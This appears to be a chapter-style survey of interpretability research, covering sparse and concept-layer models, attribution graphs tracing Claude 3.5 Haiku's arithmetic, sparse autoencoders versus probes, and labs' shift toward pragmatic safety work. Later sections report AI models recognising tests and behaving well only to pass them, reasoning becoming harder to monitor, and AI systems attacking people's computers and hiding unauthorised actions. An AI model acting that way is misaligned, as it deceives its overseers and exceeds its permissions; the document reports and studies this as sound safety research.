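Getting readable circuits from existing models would take less compute than training new models to have them. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt by training a sparse model alongside a small dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's at every stage. They gave the dense model a double-quoted string, changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model to "single", and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quote. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a smaller effect. These results suggest that the two models represent some of the same things, but the evidence is limited to two examples in a four-layer model.

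In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each weight matrix W of a trained model as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. This creates a set of intermediate units, each of which connects to only a few inputs and a few outputs, so researchers can find circuits by removing the units one at a time.

Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in the smallest version of GPT-2. The small errors in each matrix added up, leaving the model with a loss of 3.90. Adjusting the remaining nonzero numbers lowered the loss to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a sparse model they trained from scratch. Their method used 20.6 million tokens, under 1% of the 2.9 billion used to train the sparse model. In Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights, they replaced only one matrix.

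The saving does not count the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The comparison is also less demanding than it sounds, because both models kept about a third as many weights as GPT-2 has in those matrices, whereas Gao and colleagues' sparsest models kept a thousandth. Yan and colleagues warn against assuming that each unit works independently or has a single meaning.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) simplified only the attention between tokens. They continued training a model with 7 billion weights while penalising every connection through which one token could pass information to another. The model ended up using 0.44% of these connections, and its loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. Across the models they tested, circuits for particular tasks needed up to 100 times fewer connections between parts of the model.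 The layers of neurons stayed dense, however, so the method makes it easier to see where information goes than what the model does with it.

Some ordinary models may need less modification than researchers had assumed to make their circuits readable. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of a model's own neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders.

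### Fewer active neurons, or named concepts

Developers can also limit how many neurons are active instead of how many weights are nonzero. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can respond to each token. A language model described what each of 100 neurons responded to, then used the description to tell text that activated the neuron from text that did not. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

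Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with 98% probability. Eleven neurons are enough to keep 95% of that probability, and removing them cuts the probability to a fifth. One of the eleven represents hunger, and reversing it makes unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. Across 15 other prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons. Korznikov and colleagues found these circuits by setting all the other neurons to zero, so the circuits need the same checks for faithfulness as Drori's.

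The largest of these readable models trained from scratch is Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) placed a layer of named concepts just before the model's output. To train it, they built a library of over 33,000 concepts and a program that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with them. The score of each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and from a remainder that the concepts do not cover. A user can therefore see which concepts raised a token's score, and can strengthen or suppress those concepts.

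On standard tests, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. In experiments with smaller models, the concept layer slightly reduced performance, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Making nearly every weight zero reduces performance far more, but it also explains much more of the model. With a concept layer, an ordinary transformer still computes how strongly each concept applies, so only the last step is readable, as in the network that compares birds with prototypes.

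Someone who can adjust the concepts may still be unable to use them to fix a mistake. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a study of Steerling-8B and an ordinary Qwen model, concluded that mechanistic methods could not correct language models' errors, even when the models represented the relevant information almost perfectly.

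## Tracing the computations of a production language model

Sparse training and concept layers only help with models built to be readable, but most people use models trained to perform well. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing computations in one such model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which it had released five months earlier. The researchers trained a second network to imitate Haiku's layers of neurons using parts that are easier to read, then worked out how those parts, rather than Haiku's own neurons, influence one another.

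### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. A *sparse autoencoder* converts the activity of one layer of a model into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activity from that list. Each number gives the strength of one feature, and each feature has its own direction in the layer's activity. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt activity and penalises the use of many features at once.

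In the earlier example of five features that share two neurons, the autoencoder would score each feature against the activity that a cat face produces, then set every score below a threshold, such as 0.5, to zero. Only "cat face" would remain, with a score of 1, and multiplying its direction by 1 would restore the original activity.

An autoencoder describes what is in a layer's activity but not how the layer computed it. A *transcoder* takes the input to a layer of neurons and learns to produce that layer's output, again through a few active features, so it can stand in for the layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads a token's vector at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's neurons and of every later layer's. If x is the vector at layer ℓ, the strengths a of the features there and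 the imitation ŷ of the neurons' output are

aℓ = J(Eℓ xℓ)

ŷℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ aℓ

E and D are tables of learned weights, and J replaces values below a threshold with zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active for each token.

### From features to a graph

Swapping all the layers of neurons for the transcoder gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues found that, for a small research model with 18 layers, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it left out tokens that the original predicted incorrectly or that were very easy to predict. The 50% figure does not apply to Haiku, where the transcoder's normalised error in reproducing the neurons' output was 21.7%, nearly twice the 11.5% for the small model.

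Errors like these build up from layer to layer. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add *error nodes*, which restore whatever the transcoder missed. They also copy the original model's attention proportions and hold them fixed. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt. Because the corrections force this agreement, it is not evidence that the features are right.

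An *attribution graph* shows how much the active features contribute to one another and to the output. With attention fixed, one feature's contribution to another is the first feature's strength multiplied by the total weight of the direct routes between them. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature receives 1.5 from "Dallas" (a strength of 3 and a weight of 0.5), 0.4 from "state" and 0.3 from an error node. Its total input is 2.2, of which the error node's 0.3 has no known source.

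Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. A pruning program keeps the ones that matter most to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, which explain about 80% of the behaviour that the full set did. There can still be hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group similar features by hand.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly. Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues checked it by changing Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and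 activated ones for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

In the clearest example, Haiku is given 36 + 59 and works out the approximate size of the answer and its last digit in parallel.

When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. On another path, which uses only the last digits, a feature for 6 plus 9 activates one for sums that end in 5. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two results together give the right answer. Combined this way, the paths could give the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. Ameisen and colleagues also found a path of intermediate precision.

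The features that look up a pair of digits are there for a mathematical reason. No single feature can recognise a sum directly from the two numbers. Before the threshold, its input is some quantity u that depends on the first number plus another quantity v that depends on the second. If f(x, y) = u(x) + v(y), then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" adds a contribution from each number and is active when the total is above a threshold. It would need to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them would also be above the threshold. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, in which separate features recognise particular pairs.

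Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths, one for the size of the sum and one for its last digit, by reversing the sign of some features. When they reversed the features for a last digit of 6, Haiku answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for a last digit of 9, Haiku answered 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. The experiment is better evidence that Haiku computes size and last digit separately than it is for any exact rule about what happens when one path fails.

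The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in text that isn't about arithmetic. One passage cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and Haiku has to predict the year of publication. The correct year is 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

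When asked how it got 95, Haiku gave the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model produced 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before. They think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and that this was separate from how it learned to do them. Lipton had described a similar split between a model that chose moves in a game and another that learned to explain them. Haiku's explanation is a valid way to get 95, so a reader can't tell from the text that the model did something else.

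Ameisen and colleagues note that other researchers, starting from how language models represent numbers, had found evidence of something like the Clock method. They think the features show essentially the same method at high and low precision, but say there may be a more compact way to divide up the computation.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even these explain only a small fraction of what happens inside the model.

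Error nodes are sometimes the main obstacle. In one test, someone asked for malware in a sentence full of misspellings and random capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request.

Fixing the attention proportions hides other steps. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traces this answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", which is true but doesn't explain why Haiku chose that option, because attention picked it out and the method copies attention without explaining it. In a separate investigation, the researchers found three features that seem to mark correct answers, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

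The graphs also contain only active features, although a feature's inactivity can be the reason for an answer. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, but a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them. Explaining why the model invented a fact may require finding out why these features were inactive. The researchers discovered this mechanism by comparing Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin.

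A transcoder with more features leaves fewer errors, but its features become more specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. Researchers can also mislabel features. The team at first labelled a feature for 6 plus 9 as one for sums ending in 5. They could correct this by checking all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but there is no complete list of, for example, the reasons to refuse a request.

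Finally, the replacement may reach the right output by different steps from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the corrected replacement and the original, then compared the effects. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers where the changes had the largest effect. These tests can confirm the outline of a mechanism, but not every connection in a graph.

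Lindsey and colleagues warn that if the method found no problem in a model, this would be weak evidence that the model is safe. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous mechanism, and an audit would find the mechanism, if present, 25% of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 7.7%. An audit with a 95% detection rate would reduce it to about 0.6%.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

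A *linear probe* is among the simplest ways to detect one particular thing in a model's activity. Researchers collect prompts with known labels, such as harmful and harmless, and fit a weight to each value in that activity so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that linear probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. The team had predicted the opposite because a detector built from a few meaningful features ought to cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

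*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion on other tasks. Simple methods did about as well as autoencoders at finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, two uses for which autoencoders had at first looked promising. The two groups share some members, so their findings are not fully independent.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that DeepMind's test gave little evidence about whether autoencoders find a model's real concepts. He argued that even a perfect list of concepts might not produce a better detector than an ordinary probe. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the team had also changed its mind because of several other failed applications and known defects, such as missing features. Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept might differ slightly from the "harmful intent"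 that people had labelled. In that case, an autoencoder might still be better at finding the concept the model uses, even though a probe would be better at finding the one people meant.

Marks is right that one detection task cannot show whether a decomposition is accurate. But the comparison favours the tool that needs fewer resources when the user already knows what to look for and has labelled examples.

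### More than one way to divide up the activity

Even an autoencoder that rebuilds a layer's activity perfectly can identify the wrong features. In the example with two neurons, a flower and a car front together score highest as a cat face, so the autoencoder would detect only a cat face, at a strength of 0.62, although there is no cat in the picture. Multiplying the cat-face direction by 0.62 exactly rebuilds the activity of the flower and car front. Training would favour this description because it has no error and uses one feature instead of two.

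*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that sparse autoencoders do not provide a unique decomposition of real models either. It also cites a 2026 finding that separately trained autoencoders can disagree about individual features but agree about the subspaces those features occupy. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a group of directions. Similarly, two surveyors can draw different pairs of axes on the same floor and still agree about where the floor is.

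A connection between two named features in an attribution graph may therefore depend partly on the training run that produced the features. This is less of a problem for the account of addition than for most others, because the researchers could check the features on every sum and change Haiku's answers roughly as predicted. Both checks are weaker for vaguer subjects. Hu and colleagues add that if changing a component has an effect, this shows that the component matters, but not what it does. Other parts of a network can also compensate for a part that researchers remove.

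If Cammarata is right that neurons are already readable, researchers could avoid some of these difficulties by studying the network itself. But when Ameisen and colleagues compared neurons with transcoder features, they found the features easier to interpret.

### Why the laboratories changed their aims

Anthropic's graphs belonged to a larger programme of reverse-engineering, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. Researchers divide a network into components, describe each one, work out how they interact, and test the result. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely.

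The team gives its reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It was disappointed by how little progress ambitious work, including its own, had made. The errors in methods such as sparse autoencoders showed no sign of going away. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered, which was large models reasoning at length and acting over many steps. Meanwhile, models had begun to behave in ways that made safety problems easier to study directly, such as acting differently when they recognised a test.

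The team spent much of 2024 trying to make autoencoders more accurate, then decided that it had learned little from their accuracy about whether they were useful. It now recommends choosing a practical task where success would show progress towards safety, and trying the simplest method first. It calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and does not rule out that it could work.

Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the model's release in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers derived a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and when they subtracted it from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8%. They understood very little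 of the mechanism, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the single direction. The DeepMind team warns that such a change can have side effects, so researchers have to check that the new behaviour results from reduced awareness of the test.

Anthropic's team described a similar shift on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to concentrate on fully understanding how networks work. It now prioritises research that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with studies of model behaviour at other levels of detail.

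One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading what models write may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computers and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic needs to find out why, and Lindsey says the answer often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

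### Using partial evidence to investigate a model

The June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes how researchers investigate worrying behaviour in a model. They find a transcript of the behaviour and look for features that were active at the time, such as ones for distress or for awareness of being tested. They can then search other transcripts for the same features or use them to build an attribution graph. But a short transcript can contain thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them from features that represent only grammar or particular words.

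Three researchers in an Anthropic programme tried averaging a language model's activity over a whole message before giving it to a sparse autoencoder. They trained autoencoders on the activity of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, and used them to study a conversation in which an AI assistant is asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The assistant answers 95, but the right answer is 88. An ordinary autoencoder's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature from the averaged activity concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

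This helped identify the kind of failure but does not explain why the assistant chose 95. A wrong answer to a puzzle is also a much simpler case than an attack on someone's computer. In a wider comparison, another language model chose the averaged features as the better full description of a message 77% of the time. However, averaging discards specific words, so using these features to pick the right message from a set of ten was 74% accurate, compared with 95% for ordinary features.

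In an April 2026 paper, Anthropic found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they influence its outputs, according to a summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* feed. If a distress feature is active while a model misbehaves, researchers therefore have reason to test whether it contributed.

Some newer tools, such as the Jacobian lens, work without dividing activity into features. The lens estimates how small changes at an intermediate layer tend to affect the model's later output, and uses these estimates to list the concepts represented at that layer. The October issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports an improved version that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, partly because it discards positions in the text that gave noisy estimates.

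### The case for the ambitious aim

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique, argues that choosing research by its immediate results favours whatever scores best, even if it produces little understanding. According to the critique, methods that look inside a model need more resources than the black-box methods they compete with. It concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the measurements, because in practice the second goal crowds out the first.

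Open-ended study can also find things that nobody would have thought to test. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, although the researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only at the end of the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" made Haiku write a different line that ended in "habit". When the researchers inserted a planned word into 25 other poems, the model ended the line with it 70% of the time. The DeepMind team accepts that sparse autoencoders are good at this kind of discovery.

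Marks doubts that complete understanding would add much. He argues that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. That is reasonable for finding and correcting particular faults, as the Sonnet 4.5 audit did with one direction. It is less convincing for showing that a model has no dangerous mechanism, since a partial account could miss that mechanism. Hendrycks and Hiscott had the same worry about rare cases, but they concluded that researchers should give up the ambitious aim.

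### Amodei's goal and METR's review

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the ambitious aim to building a brain scanner for AI. A scan would very likely reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power, where its safeguards fail, and what other weaknesses it has. He thought it very likely that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years. He also set Anthropic the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

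Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, most of them still unidentified. He wanted interpretability research to move quickly because AI might advance too fast for it to catch up.

With 2027 less than a month away, Anthropic is still well short of the nearer goal. Its researchers can use internal evidence to find some problems, but they can't yet reliably find most of them. In October 2026, an outside review of the company's safety claims found much the same gap.

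Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed that part of the company's risk report. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that also covers METR's questions about the report's methods, describes the company's safety culture as relatively strong but still inadequate.

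METR's best guess was still that Anthropic was right about the risk. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than the company's safeguards or alignment training, so the conclusion might not hold for a more capable model with the same safeguards.
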